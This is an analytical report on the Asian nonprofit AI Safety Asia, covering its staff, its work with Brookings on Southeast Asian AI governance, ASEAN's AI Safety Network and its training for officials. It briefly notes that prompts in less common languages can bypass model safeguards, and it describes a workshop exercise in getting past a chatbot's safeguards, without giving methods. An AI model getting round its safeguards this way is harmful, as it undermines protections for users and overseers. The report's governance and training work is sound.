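# AI Safety Asia (AISA) and its work on AI governance capacity in Asia

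## Who runs AI Safety Asia and what it is trying to do

AI Safety Asia (AISA) is a nonprofit founded in 2024 that works on AI governance in Asia, beginning with Southeast Asia. Its staff train officials and legislators, publish research on AI policy, and bring governments together with technical experts. They aim to improve AI safety governance, meaning laws, guidelines and other public policies for reducing the risks of AI systems.

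*AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025) makes the fullest case for starting in Southeast Asia. AISA, which Lyantoniette Chua co-founded, produced the report with the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. The region has over 700 million people, many of them young. The share of the population online doubled in a decade to more than 73 percent in 2024, and the digital economy may approach $1 trillion by 2030. Yet the United States, China and Europe write most of the rules for AI, because computing power, talent and money are concentrated there. Chua and her co-authors worry that those rules will become fixed before Southeast Asian governments have helped write them.

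People outside AISA make much the same case. According to Woo and Yeoh's *The Balancing Act*, nearly half of the region's companies have taken AI beyond pilot projects, a higher rate than the global average, while technical skill in AI safety remains scarce. The Brookings commentary *AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement* argues that richer countries should care too, because prompts in less common languages can bypass a model's safeguards, which makes a weakness in one language a risk for everyone. The region does have a small voice in international AI safety discussions. Indonesia sent a delegate to the first international AI summit, and a widely cited set of priorities for AI safety research is named after Singapore.

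That first summit took place at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom in November 2023, and the series reached New Delhi in February 2026. The governments at Bletchley issued a declaration on "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The main regional forum is the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which had ten members in August 2025, with Timor-Leste due to join that October. ASEAN works by consensus, so governments with different priorities can block a common position. On AI, it has so far relied on voluntary guides.

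AISA's work deals with both catastrophic and societal risks. Chua and colleagues use "catastrophic risk" to mean an improbable but extreme outcome, such as human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation after people lose control of an AI system. Societal risks, such as job losses, disinformation and tension between communities, are more probable and do not threaten human survival.

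### Founders, staff and advisers

Edward Tsoi (full name Tsoi Mang Hin) came to AI from business and charity work. He led the Asia-Pacific business of a start-up, sat on the board of Amnesty International Hong Kong, and founded Connecting Myanmar, a Hong Kong charity that has supported education in Myanmar since 2011. These details come from his undated World Economic Forum profile, *Tsoi Mang Hin*, which lists him as AISA's co-founder and chief executive. The August 2025 programme for the launch of Brookings' *AI safety governance in Southeast Asia* (2025) listed him only as co-founder.

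Chua was chief editor of the 2025 report, and was then titled co-founder and executive director for strategic futures and global affairs. An appendix reprints part of an opinion piece in which Chua and two co-authors proposed a single plan for three successive chairs of ASEAN. Malaysia would start a regional AI safety network in 2025, the Philippines would build expertise in 2026, and Singapore would finish in 2027 with a Southeast Asian declaration on AI governance.

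Of the three co-founders, Supheakmungkol Sarin has the most technical background. He grew up in Cambodia after the genocide and earned a doctorate at Waseda University in Japan. At Google he worked on technology for 35 languages with few digital resources. He then became head of data and AI ecosystems at the World Economic Forum, where he helped establish its AI Governance Alliance. These details come from his undated Tech Policy Press contributor page, *Supheakmungkol Sarin*, which lists him as AISA's chief research officer.

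That title differs from the earlier ones. In August 2025, the report and the launch programme both listed Sarin as executive director but not as a co-founder, although they listed Tsoi and Chua as co-founders. By December 2025, the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association's *Is Artificial Intelligence a threat to democracy?*, a podcast episode from a conference in Kuala Lumpur, described him as a co-founder. He most likely moved from running the organisation to leading its research after August 2025. It is unclear why the earlier documents left out his role as a founder.

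The August 2025 report lists Alejandro Reyes as an adviser, and AI Safety Asia (2026), a press release of 2 March, lists him as chief strategy officer. Reyes teaches international relations in Hong Kong. The Asia Global Institute's *Alejandro Reyes* records that he spent two years as a senior policy adviser at Global Affairs Canada, the country's foreign ministry, and earlier, in 2002, advised the Canadian foreign minister. The University of Hong Kong's undated *Associated faculty members* still lists him as an adviser to AISA, which it describes as a "research and learning group".

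Michael Bąk was head of policy by December 2025 and held the same post in August 2026, when he spoke at the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Thailand (FCCT), according to FCCT's *AI, power and global governance* (2026). An undated profile, Tech Policy Press' *Michael L. Bąk*, gives his title as head of policy and network. Before AISA, he worked on public policy at Facebook, held senior posts at the United Nations and the US Agency for International Development, and directed the Forum on Information and Democracy in Paris. Anonyo Mitra was capacity-building lead in August 2025. Adrian Mak, a lawyer, is chief of staff for global affairs, according to another undated profile, Tech Policy Press' *Adrian Mak*.

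This is a team with more experience of policy, diplomacy and advocacy than of technical research on AI safety. Some of its advisers fill the gap. The 2025 report's list of roundtable speakers marks five people as advisers to AISA, so there may have been others who never spoke at one:

- Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative
- Esben Kran, founder of the research group Apart Research and co-founder of the European Network for AI Safety
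- Hammam Riza, president of an Indonesian body for AI research and industry, and his country's delegate to the UK summit
- Hoda Alkhzaimi, co-chair of a World Economic Forum council on cyber security
- Reyes, before he became an officer

Riza also links AISA to the main international assessment of the science. The British government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety expert advisory panel members* shows that Indonesia nominated him to the advisory panel for that work. AISA's advisers are less useful as independent sources. Reyes moderated the launch of the 2025 report and Trager was a panellist at the launch, but the Brookings programme listed both men only by their outside posts, so its readers would have taken them for outsiders.

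It is unclear where AISA has its legal seat. The Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry *AI Safety Asia (AISA)*, last modified in March 2026, lists "Manila". That same month, AISA datelined its press release Hong Kong, where Tsoi and Reyes have long-standing ties. Bąk lives in Bangkok. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's listing *Project Manager, AI Governance Training* offers remote work within ASEAN, which does not include Hong Kong, on a "remote-first team". All this is consistent with people working from wherever they live. Neither the directory entry nor the press release names a board of directors or a country of registration, and without the latter an outsider does not know which regulator, if any, holds AISA's accounts.

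### From three pillars to less harm

A theory of change is an organisation's account of how its activities lead to the result it wants. AISA clearly states its activities and the results it wants. Its work has three "pillars": convening, research and capacity-building, the last of which means giving officials and institutions the knowledge, staff, tools and contacts they need to govern AI. In its text for the Civic Tech Field Guide, AISA says it believes well-governed AI in Asia will lower catastrophic risk, reduce harm to society and open up fairer development for 60 percent of the world's population. The steps connecting the activities to these results have to be pieced together from several documents.

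Tech Nonprofit Job Board's *AISA Governance Academy* (2025) says AISA's training should give officials and junior researchers the "knowledge, skills, and connections" to manage risks and make informed decisions. It says the work starts in the Philippines and Indonesia. *Building National Capacity*, the outline of a session for parliamentarians with four AISA speakers, argues that governments without technical skills make poorly informed decisions and so fail to prevent harm.

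AISA's own research gives some reason to doubt the assumption behind its training, that missing knowledge is what holds policy back. Chua and colleagues found that governments in the region tend to fold AI into plans for the digital economy while safety "takes a backseat". They attribute this to limited staff time, the priority of growth, and a sense that AI's economic promise is more certain than the science of its dangers. A course can change how an official sees the science, but it does much less to change a ministry's priorities and gives a junior civil servant no new authority. Trainees also have to stay in relevant jobs long enough to use what they learned.

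AI Safety Asia said in March 2026 that its research is meant to ensure that "regional expertise informs both national decisions and international debates". This can work only if the people who draft rules read the research, and if a shortage of good regional analysis is part of why Asia has so little say. The 2025 report again points to another cause, attributing the dominance of the big powers to their computing power, talent and finance. Research cannot change those advantages, but it could plausibly help in smaller ways, such as by preparing a small delegation better for a negotiation.

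AISA's argument for convening is the most developed of the three. It uses the term "AI crisis diplomacy" for governments preparing to coordinate before an AI incident crosses borders. AISA argues that trust lets regulators in two countries call each other, compare what they are seeing and check it before a dispute escalates, and that they can build this trust by testing AI systems together. In a funding proposal for the India summit, AISA also said a meeting should lead to follow-up calls with interested governments, then to pilot projects or working groups with named leads. This approach assumes that contacts survive changes of staff and that officials who trust one another are also allowed to share what they know, which they may not be when an incident touches national security.

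Better national rules are then supposed to give Asia a stronger voice. Chua and co-authors make this link explicit in their opinion piece, writing that ASEAN's part in the global debate "hinges on ASEAN's ability to get its own house in order". The members would have to agree, which is difficult when Singapore ranked 11th in the world on a 2024 index of responsible AI and Laos and Myanmar fell in the bottom 15 percent. The larger powers would also have to be willing to listen to a bloc that has agreed. In August 2026 the FCCT described Washington and Beijing as each trying to set the global standard, which does not suggest that they would be open to one from ASEAN.

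The last step, from rules and voice to less harm, depends on the kind of harm. National rules can reduce societal risks fairly directly, because a government can act at home against deepfake fraud or set terms for how banks and employers use AI. Catastrophic risks are harder to reduce this way because the most capable systems are built by companies in a few countries, chiefly the United States and China. A law passed in Indonesia or the Philippines has little influence on how those companies train their systems. Any effect would have to come through international agreements, joint testing or conditions on access to Asian markets. AISA states the result it hopes for but doesn't describe this route, which is inferred here.

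Eileen Donahoe raised the same difficulty at a session of the New Delhi summit. She asked how middle powers and countries of the Global Majority (the developing countries where most of the world's people live) can act on AI safety when they do not control where frontier AI comes from. Her examples, in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, were the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus on research priorities. Both add to shared knowledge but do not oblige developers to do anything. AISA's theory is therefore much more convincing for societal harms than for catastrophic ones.

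### How AISA describes itself

AISA's descriptions of itself have changed over time on which of the two matters more. DOST-ASTI's *AI Safety Asia and DOST presents Virtual Roundtable* (2024), an October 2024 announcement from a Philippine government science institute, described AISA as "dedicated to reducing catastrophic AI risks". In the Paris Peace Forum's *RAISE SEA* (2025), about a project to model possible AI disruptions, AISA kept that emphasis and promised an "Asia Way" of cooperative governance that would "mitigate catastrophic outcomes".

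The Brookings report of August 2025 describes AISA's purpose more mildly, without mentioning catastrophes. The aim is to "minimise the risks of AI adoption" while helping societies adopt AI safely, with Asia as a leading "safe and responsible AI innovator". By March 2026, AISA opened its description with the line that progress in AI "must begin with people", and centred its work on "durable governance infrastructure", by which it meant regional research, peer learning and help with implementation.

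Read in order, these suggest that AISA started with a focus on catastrophic risk and moved towards safe adoption and institution-building. Audience may explain some of the difference. A ministry that wants AI investment will find "safe adoption" easier to support than talk of extinction, and a peace forum has reason to prefer the graver language. But audience does not explain everything, because AISA also used the adoption wording in the India summit funding proposal on Manifund, where many donors care about catastrophic AI risk.

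AISA's older concern with catastrophic risk remains. The directory entry still puts it first, though its text may be older than the March 2026 edit. The 2025 report is stronger evidence, because in it Chua and her co-authors call frontier and catastrophic risks "a major blind spot across the board" and urge ASEAN to work out a common position on them. The descriptions indicate how AISA wants particular readers to see it. None of them gives figures for how it divides its money and staff time between the two kinds of risk, so they are a poor guide to that split.

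The crisis-diplomacy work may come closest to showing how AISA connects the two. Its scenarios are a deepfake that sours relations between two states before anyone can verify it, a cyberattack that spreads across jurisdictions, and an autonomous system that runs in one country from servers in another and causes damage in a third. Each starts as a societal harm or an ordinary security incident. In the proposal, AISA said it was concentrating on them because, without ways to coordinate, near-term shocks could "cascade into wider diplomatic or systemic failures".

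## The roundtables and the report on Southeast Asian AI policy

AISA's report with Brookings grew out of six panel discussions that AISA held between September 2024 and March 2025. They covered the ten countries then in ASEAN, plus Timor-Leste, and more than 1,000 people took part. Every session had the theme "AI Safety: X Risks or Spectrum of Risks?", where "X risks" means existential risks such as human extinction. The speakers discussed how much governments should worry about extreme dangers when they also have to deal with disinformation, job losses and ordinary policy work.

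### From panel remarks to country profiles

Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore each had their own session. Malaysia shared one with Thailand, Brunei with Laos and Vietnam, and Cambodia with Myanmar and Timor-Leste. AISA invited at least one AI governance specialist for each country, a local where possible, and brought together a mix of officials, academics, business people and members of civil society.

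Chua and colleagues report "over 30" panelists in their main text and 29 in their appendix on method, but their list of speakers, which they call exhaustive, has 25 names. Moderators and people who dropped out may account for the difference. Even the highest number is small for eleven countries, especially since some speakers, such as an official from the European Commission, came to give an outside view. Several profiles therefore start from the remarks of one or two people.

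To write each country's profile, the researchers took the main points from the discussion and filled the gaps from government documents, academic work and reports by international organisations. They then sent the draft to the panelists who had spoken about that country and revised it in response. This should have caught factual errors, but it also let officials comment on how the report described their own government, a drawback that Chua and colleagues don't discuss.

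The report acknowledges other limits. The profiles are not comprehensive, and countries that shared a session may have received less attention. Panelists from civil society mostly talked about government policy and said little about their own sector's work. They may have had little to report, or the officials on the panels may have drawn the conversation towards government.

The recommendations are less closely tied to the roundtables. Chua and colleagues write on the report's web page that the discussions helped to produce them, but explain in the appendix that the panels did not discuss them directly. The recommendations are the authors' own, so the large attendance is not evidence that the region's experts support them.

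### Six countries ahead and five behind

The report covers national policy up to June 2025. By then, Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and the Philippines all had national AI strategies and had adopted, or nearly adopted, broad voluntary rules for developing and using AI. Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Timor-Leste had not published a strategy and had fewer rules. Singapore was well ahead of the other countries. AISA's online policy tracker listed 45 AI policy documents for Singapore since 2020 and 23 for the Philippines, the next highest, although many of these are unrelated to safety.

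The governments also have different priorities, and a common ASEAN policy has to satisfy all of them. The Philippines fears for the jobs in its large outsourcing industry, while Vietnam treats data protection as a matter of national security. Malaysia hopes AI will help it become a high-income country. In Myanmar, which is in a civil war, discussion is mostly about immediate problems such as misinformation and cybercrime.

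Nearly all the countries had neglected frontier AI. Only Singapore and Thailand had rules for the risks of generative AI, which produces text or images. ASEAN issued a guide to generative AI in January 2025, but its policies did not yet cover AI agents, which act with little supervision, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or surpass people across a wide range of mental tasks.

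Brunei is the report's best example of how a country can catch up with few resources. In May 2024 its communications regulator formed a working group of 25 experts from government, universities and industry. By July the group had a draft guide on AI governance and ethics ready for public comment. It worked this fast because it adapted seven principles from ASEAN's guide. Seventeen organisations and other stakeholders commented on the draft, and the regulator released the final version in April 2025. Panelists said Brunei was also looking at British principles for its planned cybersecurity law. They did not see this as a loss of sovereignty, because the government was adapting others' work to local conditions.

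However, the guide is voluntary and doesn't bring Brunei up to the regional baseline that Chua and colleagues suggest, which is a national AI strategy, broad voluntary rules, and some policy on frontier AI. Judging by its profile, Brunei had only the voluntary rules. AISA can't take credit for the guide, since the draft came out two months before the first roundtable and seven months before the one on Brunei.

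### The matrix and the ten recommendations

Chua and colleagues sort the region's priorities with an Eisenhower matrix, a grid that ranks tasks by urgency and importance. They rate five tasks highest on both: bringing every country up to the baseline, preparing for frontier AI, training a regional pool of experts, making national rules compatible, and gaining more seats in international bodies. They rate AI safety research as urgent but only moderately important for the region, because most countries can't afford it. Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines could lead that research and share the results. They rate planning for catastrophic risk as highly important but only moderately urgent.

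The report makes ten recommendations for acting on these priorities. Four are for ASEAN to carry out by 2028, and six are for national governments to carry out by 2030.

| For | Recommendation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ASEAN | Make national rules compatible without imposing a single law | Decide which countries' safety standards count as equivalent |
| ASEAN | Work pragmatically with outside powers | Sign agreements with Western, Indian and Chinese AI safety bodies, which have little contact with one another |
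| ASEAN | Set up formal cooperation on AI safety | Share accident logs from self-driving cars and records of attacks on chatbots |
| ASEAN | Agree a common position on frontier and catastrophic risks | Create the SAFER taskforce |
| Governments | Start with cheap, easy measures | Adapt ASEAN's guides and send civil servants on courses |
| Governments | Add frontier AI to existing policy | Review its risks regularly in security, education and health care |
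| Governments | Set priorities by readiness and national strengths | Pass privacy and cybersecurity laws before attempting more advanced measures |
| Governments | Carry out existing policies and collect better data | Begin with key sectors such as health or electricity |
| Governments | Make decision-making more formal | Adopt conflict-of-interest rules for outside advisers |
| Governments | Take a larger part in international work | Help write technical standards for AI |

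Much of this builds on ASEAN's Responsible AI Roadmap, a policy paper from early 2025. Chua and colleagues compare each recommendation with the roadmap and mark three as absent from it: the advice on outside powers, the common position on frontier and catastrophic risks, and the call for more international work.

The most ambitious proposal is the Southeast Asia Frontier AI and Emergency Risk (SAFER) Special Taskforce. Its members would identify the frontier and catastrophic risks that directly affect the region's governments, then run scenario exercises for officials based on those risks. They would also monitor AI agents and progress towards AGI, and issue regional risk assessments. A diplomatic track would help governments agree positions on issues such as computing power and data. A "technical corps" would pool experts so that the region had more people in international standards meetings.

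Chua and colleagues recognize that ASEAN may not want another committee. They would give SAFER a narrow mandate and attach it to ASEAN's AI working group or have it report to the digital ministers and their senior officials. It could draw on funds that Japan and the European Union already provide. The taskforce could also close, or merge into the working group, after a review period unless the members renewed it by consensus. This would prevent it from continuing without a purpose, but it would also let any one government shut it down by refusing to renew it.

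In the report, Chua and colleagues suggest a partial answer to the problem of consensus, which is to apply the "ASEAN Minus X" formula to AI safety. ASEAN sometimes uses this formula to let willing members go ahead with an economic agreement while the others wait. It would help a few countries start early on AI safety, but it would be less useful for reaching a common regional position, which needs everyone.

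### Can catastrophic risk wait?

Chua and colleagues rank catastrophic risk as less urgent partly because governments in the region have limited capacity. Myanmar and Timor-Leste have no consolidated data protection law, and several governments are still trying to provide basic infrastructure. Nobody has settled how to manage catastrophic AI risk, even in rich countries that spend heavily on it. The United Kingdom announced £100 million for AI safety research up to 2030, and the centre that serves as Singapore's AI safety institute has about $37 million. Chua and colleagues therefore want governments to build basic skills first and leave extreme risks to ASEAN, which could track them for all its members. They accept that the problem may be urgent globally.

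The report also cites a survey in which AISA asked everyone at the roundtables how governments should divide their resources between existential and societal risks. Close to 70 percent favoured societal risks. The respondents included students, researchers, people from industry and government staff, but all of them had chosen to attend an event about AI safety. They may worry more about extinction than the general public does, in which case the survey understates the public's preference for societal risks. Or they may have come because AI already affected their work, which would bias the result the other way. The survey also doesn't show how soon any danger will arrive, because it asked only about the division of resources.

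Fast progress in AI is the main reason to doubt the ranking. Chua and colleagues' programme for national governments runs until 2030, yet they cite a United Nations expert panel, which reported in May 2025 that industry leaders and experts thought AGI could emerge "within this decade". If both timetables held, governments would be finishing the basics just as AGI arrived.

Online fraud is a smaller example of how quickly a frontier problem can become an ordinary one. The February 2025 Brookings commentary, co-written by roundtable panelist Jam Kraprayoon, warned that AI agents could let the region's scam centres operate on a much larger scale. Agents at the time were "mediocre", completing a full scam in 36 percent of attempts in one test. They have since become far more capable, so any government that put the problem off had less time than it expected.

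The ranking is sensible for national budgets, because a risk can be urgent without these governments being able to do anything useful about it. At the New Delhi session in February 2026, according to Digital Watch, the technology investor Jaan Tallinn said the most serious danger was the "cut-throat race" towards superintelligence inside the leading AI companies, and called for a slowdown. A ministry in Laos can't slow that race, and any money it moved from cybersecurity to research on extinction risk would probably be wasted.

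It is much weaker for ASEAN. Talks and scenario exercises cost little compared with research, and the report notes that regional governance "requires significant diplomatic lead time". If ASEAN starts planning a body only once the danger is obvious, that body will probably come too late. The report's proposals reflect this better than its matrix does. SAFER's plan would have started in 2025, and the matrix already puts frontier AI, the most likely source of a catastrophe, among the most urgent tasks.

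### What ASEAN has done since

ASEAN's largest step on AI safety since the roundtables is the ASEAN AI Safety Network, or ASEAN AI SAFE. On 26 October 2025 in Kuala Lumpur, ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration establishing it. Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network* describes it as voluntary. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* explains that the network is meant to pool expertise, guide policy and promote good practice in support of ASEAN's digital officials and its AI working group. The network has a broader role than SAFER would have had and puts less emphasis on extreme risks.

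The ASEAN AI Safety Network has been slow to set up. In *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*, delivered in August 2025, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao (2025), looked forward to its formal establishment by early 2026. That December, the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) reported that the launch was still to come. In January 2026, The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026) reported that Kuala Lumpur would house the secretariat. The following month, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, warned in New Delhi that standards have no effect without an agency able to enforce them. Digital Watch's summary of that session estimates that ASEAN would need another 12 to 18 months to put the network into operation, which would mean some time in 2027. It is unclear whether the network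 had begun any of its work by December 2026.

AISA supported the network, but governments were already planning it. Malaysia started the network in 2025, as proposed in the three-chair plan that Chua helped write. It was already promoting the idea that January, according to an ASEAN notice cited in the report. By July, the Philippines' Presidential Communications Office had posted a statement that the declaration was being developed. Kao's speech came two weeks before AISA and Brookings published their report. Malaysia's digital ministry counted the network among the country's own priorities as chair, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025). Chua and colleagues also credit Malaysia, and add that the idea needs "greater thought".

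The next two chairs have followed AISA's plan less closely. AISA asked the Philippines to spend 2026 on AI governance training that would bring together young people, policymakers and industry leaders. The Philippines pledged to promote safe and ethical AI, according to The Star's *Manila to put ethical AI use on Asean agenda* (2025). At the May 2026 summit, however, ASEAN's leaders welcomed its proposal for a hub to help small businesses use AI, as GMA News' *PH pushes AI hub proposal to support MSMEs* (2026) reported. The proposal aims to spread the use of AI and is at most loosely linked to governing it.

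The plan was to end with Singapore's 2027 declaration on AI governance, accompanied by a roadmap to 2030. Baharudin (2026) reports in *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* that Singapore's stated aims as chair are wider use of AI, shared AI tools and easier movement of data across borders. A declaration could still come that year, but it was not among those headline aims.

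In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister called for common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international institution to manage AI risks (CNA, *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, 2026). The same week another Singaporean minister argued that countries with different regulations could still agree on how to evaluate AI systems and report incidents (Lee, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, 2026). In making these proposals, Singapore played a role close to the international one that Chua and colleagues wanted for the region. But Singapore was the only member that already had such a role, so the proposals are weak evidence that the report made a difference.

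Other governments are still asking for things the report recommended. Indonesia urged ASEAN in June 2026 to develop a common framework for AI governance, according to Astro Awani's *Indonesia gesa ASEAN bangunkan rangka kerja tadbir urus AI bersama* (2026). The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026) reported that Malaysia called in November for more work with China on governance and safeguards. ASEAN has also finished negotiating its Digital Economy Framework Agreement, in talks that began in 2023, before AISA existed. The Inquirer says the agreement includes cooperation on AI, and ASEAN (2026) said in July that it expected the signing to take place that November.

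Binding national law has also developed separately. Vietnam proposed a Draft Law on Digital Technology Industry in July 2024, two months before AISA's first roundtable. The draft sorted AI systems into risk tiers, much as the European Union's AI Act does, and banned uses such as crime prediction. Vietnam's National Assembly passed a separate AI law in December 2025. The Philippines signalled in January 2024 that it would propose a regional framework based on its own draft legislation.

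AISA can show that it has access to officials. Its roundtables included people from government bodies in Brunei, Cambodia, the Philippines, Singapore and Timor-Leste. Lee Wan Sie, who works on AI governance at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, spoke at a roundtable and at the report's launch, according to the Brookings programme. Singapore leads ASEAN's AI working group, so she is well placed to pass on AISA's ideas, but her two appearances do not show that she did, or that any government changed a policy as a result.

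## Training for lawmakers and tools for officials

AISA ran a workshop for parliamentarians and their staff in Kuala Lumpur on 29 November 2025. It was one session of a three-day conference on parliaments and responsible AI, which the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association, the United Nations Development Programme and Malaysia's parliament organised. The workshop has the fullest public record of any AISA training. Legislators are a useful audience for AISA because they can pass binding rules.

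### A morning with parliamentarians

More than 200 parliamentarians and staff from 65 countries attended the conference, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Kuala Lumpur Declaration* (2025). AISA's workshop must have drawn far fewer. The official programme, the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association's *The Role of Parliament in Shaping the Future of Responsible AI* (2025), lists two other workshops at the same hour, and delegates could choose freely among the three. If they split evenly, about 70 people attended AISA's. The programme names no speakers for the session, but AI Safety Asia's outline lists Sarin, Bąk, Mitra and Sherly Haristya, a researcher who had earlier reviewed the Brookings report.

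AISA set four learning goals for the participants:

- understand how data, algorithms and computing power drive the rapid growth of AI
- learn the technical language of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, well enough to connect it to safety risks
- compare global and regional governance frameworks and apply the best practices at home
- recognise and counter harms to constituents, including bias, misinformation and manipulation

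The plan had three stages. Participants would first learn what AI is used for and what infrastructure the most advanced systems need. They would then turn to security and oversight, with a practical exercise in getting past a chatbot's safeguards. Finally, they would look at policy frameworks from elsewhere and work out what these meant for their own laws. The schedule set aside 90 minutes for an introduction and discussion, then, after coffee, an hour and three quarters for group work, including time to discuss the results.

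That is less than 50 minutes for each goal. However, a plenary the previous afternoon had already introduced the delegates to the same three drivers of AI progress, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Report of the Proceedings of the Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026).

The chatbot exercise probably suited the format best. A legislator who has seen safeguards fail has good reason to question a company's promise that its product is safe. But one demonstration doesn't show how often such failures happen, how much harm they cause or what a law should require of the developer.

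In a morning, a legislator could plausibly learn the basic vocabulary, the names of the main frameworks and a few good questions for a minister or a supplier. Those questions can be useful straight away. The Parliament of Kenya records that participants at another session of the conference noted that parliaments can examine government use of AI through questions, committee inquiries, budget scrutiny and public hearings, without waiting for an AI law.

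Learning to write such a law takes much longer. Drafters have to define which systems it covers, fit it to existing privacy and consumer law, and choose a regulator and penalties. The participants wanted in-house experts, specialised committees and partnerships with universities for this work. Senator Enoch Wambua, who led Kenya's delegation, called for "sustained capacity-building" for members and staff. Training staff may be more worthwhile, since many of them stay on when members lose their seats.

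Kenya's report is also the closest thing to an outside account of AISA's workshop. The delegation describes participants who wanted to know enough to "interrogate claims" about AI, to adapt foreign rules instead of copying them, and to question heavy reliance on foreign AI infrastructure. The report is weak evidence of what anyone learned, because it closely follows the wording of the official programme and includes nothing the groups produced. The delegation notes the value of exercises like the one with the chatbot but doesn't say clearly whether participants did it. Wambua spoke at one of the workshops held at the same time, on parliaments' own use of AI, so he missed at least part of AISA's.

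### Courses for officials

AISA was considering a course for civil servants by late 2024, when its technical lead mentioned one in a funding proposal for another project. That course may have become the AISA Governance Academy, which was to start in the Philippines and Indonesia. The Civic Tech Field Guide lists the Academy as one of two AISA projects, but little else about it is public, and no curriculum, graduate numbers or results are available. In its proposal for the India summit, AISA called itself a "growing capacity-builder", which would fit a programme still at an early stage.

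Officials in the region can also get training elsewhere. For example, the Asian and Pacific Training Centre for ICT for Development (APCICT), a UN body, and Thailand's Digital Economy Promotion Agency planned a one-day course in Bangkok on 18 July 2025 for invited middle-ranking and senior officials. The timetable in APCICT's *Executive Training Program on AI Governance for Policy Makers and Civil Servants* (2025) has nearly five hours of teaching and exercises, compared with three and a quarter hours at AISA's workshop.

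The AISA and APCICT trainings differ more in content than in length. APCICT spent much of its day on what AI is good for, and in one of its two exercises officials looked for uses of AI in Thai public services. In the other, they drew up priorities and a roadmap for governing AI. A single 20-minute session covered law, auditing and compliance, including the European Union's AI Act, an international standard for AI management and software for testing AI systems. AISA spent a larger share of its time on safety risks. But APCICT's trainer could be more specific, because the officials mostly worked within one legal system, while AISA's team taught legislators from many countries.

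Neither course is long by the standards of the field. The ITU Academy, the training arm of the UN's telecommunications agency, has offered a 44-hour course on AI governance in Bangkok, with simulations and other practical work. In January 2026 APCICT scheduled three days of training in Manila at the request of the Philippine Senate, according to APCICT's *AI Essentials for Policymakers and Civil Servants*. That course combined trustworthy AI with practice in writing instructions for AI tools. The Senate's request shows demand for longer training in one of the first two countries of AISA's Academy, but AISA competes there with APCICT, which has been teaching governments for much longer.

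### A database of AI policy

AISA's most practical tool for officials is the SEA AI Policy Observatory, a free website with a map and a searchable database of AI policies in Southeast Asia. Shi Hao Lee, then AISA's technical lead, began it as a thesis project at Cornell Tech in New York. *SEA Observatory* lists five kinds of information that Lee planned to collect on each of the region's 11 countries: laws and policies, reports and indexes, events, jobs and funding, and a directory of experts. On the finished site, *Mapping AI Policies Across Southeast Asia* describes a "comprehensive database" of policy developments but does not mention jobs or experts.

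Lee thought civil servants could use the tool to check that a new policy was consistent with those of other departments, learn from what neighbouring countries had tried, and look for gaps in their own rules. For example, staff at a Lao ministry writing guidance on generative AI could find Singapore's and Thailand's existing rules, compare the definitions and duties in them, and see whether another Lao ministry had addressed any of the same issues. This would save a small team days of searching through government websites, though they would still have to decide what suits Laos.

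Many of the documents are not in English, which is a serious obstacle. Lee proposed starting with clearly labelled automatic translations and later paying someone in each country to translate and summarise the documents. An automatic translation is good enough for finding a relevant policy, but a drafter who wants to borrow a clause needs a more accurate one, since a small error can turn a recommendation into a duty.

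In mid-2025 the Observatory had at least 45 documents for Singapore and 23 for the Philippines, along with 18 for Indonesia, 17 for Thailand, 16 for Vietnam and 12 for Malaysia. These figures do not measure how well each country governs AI, because a voluntary guide and a binding law each count as one document. Vietnam was fifth on the list a few months before its National Assembly passed an AI law, and Malaysia was last of the six in the year it led the creation of ASEAN's safety network. The totals also depend on what the researchers could find, which favours a government like Singapore's that publishes in English.

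A better measure would cover who has to comply with each document, who enforces it, and whether the enforcer has enough staff. According to the Parliament of Kenya, participants at the Kuala Lumpur conference similarly said that strategies and voluntary standards set a direction, but only binding rules with penalties can ensure accountability. The Observatory can help a researcher start building such a measure by putting the texts in one place.

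Keeping the database current may be harder than building it. Lee estimated the cost at about $120,500 a year, including $100,000 in wages for part-time translators, data checkers and a web developer. His appeal on Manifund raised nothing, and at the time he had a $300 grant for three months of hosting, but the site still went up. By August 2025, Chua and colleagues listed Lee as AISA's former technical lead, although the Observatory's website lists him as head of the project. The site also describes Timor-Leste as still joining ASEAN, so at least that text predates the country's admission in October 2025.

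The Civic Tech Field Guide's *AISA Policy Lab* listed the lab that runs the Observatory as active in March 2026. It is unclear how often anyone adds documents to the Observatory or how many officials use it. The only recorded use is AISA's own, in its report with Brookings. A ministry could sensibly start with the database and check anything important against the government's own publication.

### Rehearsing a crisis

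AISA intended RAISE SEA to help governments prepare for events that no existing policy covers. The Paris Peace Forum listed it in 2025 as a platform that uses AI to model disruptions in Southeast Asia, such as an AI arms race, widespread job automation, and accidents caused by "misaligned" AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Leaders would discuss the scenarios in workshops and write "Preparedness Playbooks" together.

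The idea is close to the scenario exercises that Chua and her co-authors wanted from their proposed SAFER taskforce. Most of the value would come from the workshops, since anyone can now produce a plausible scenario with a chatbot in minutes. Officials who work through a scenario together may discover that two ministries each expect the other to take charge, or that nobody has the legal power to shut a system down. A good playbook would settle these questions in advance, with named offices, contact details and a threshold for acting. That requires officials senior enough to commit their ministries, who are also the hardest to bring together for a day.

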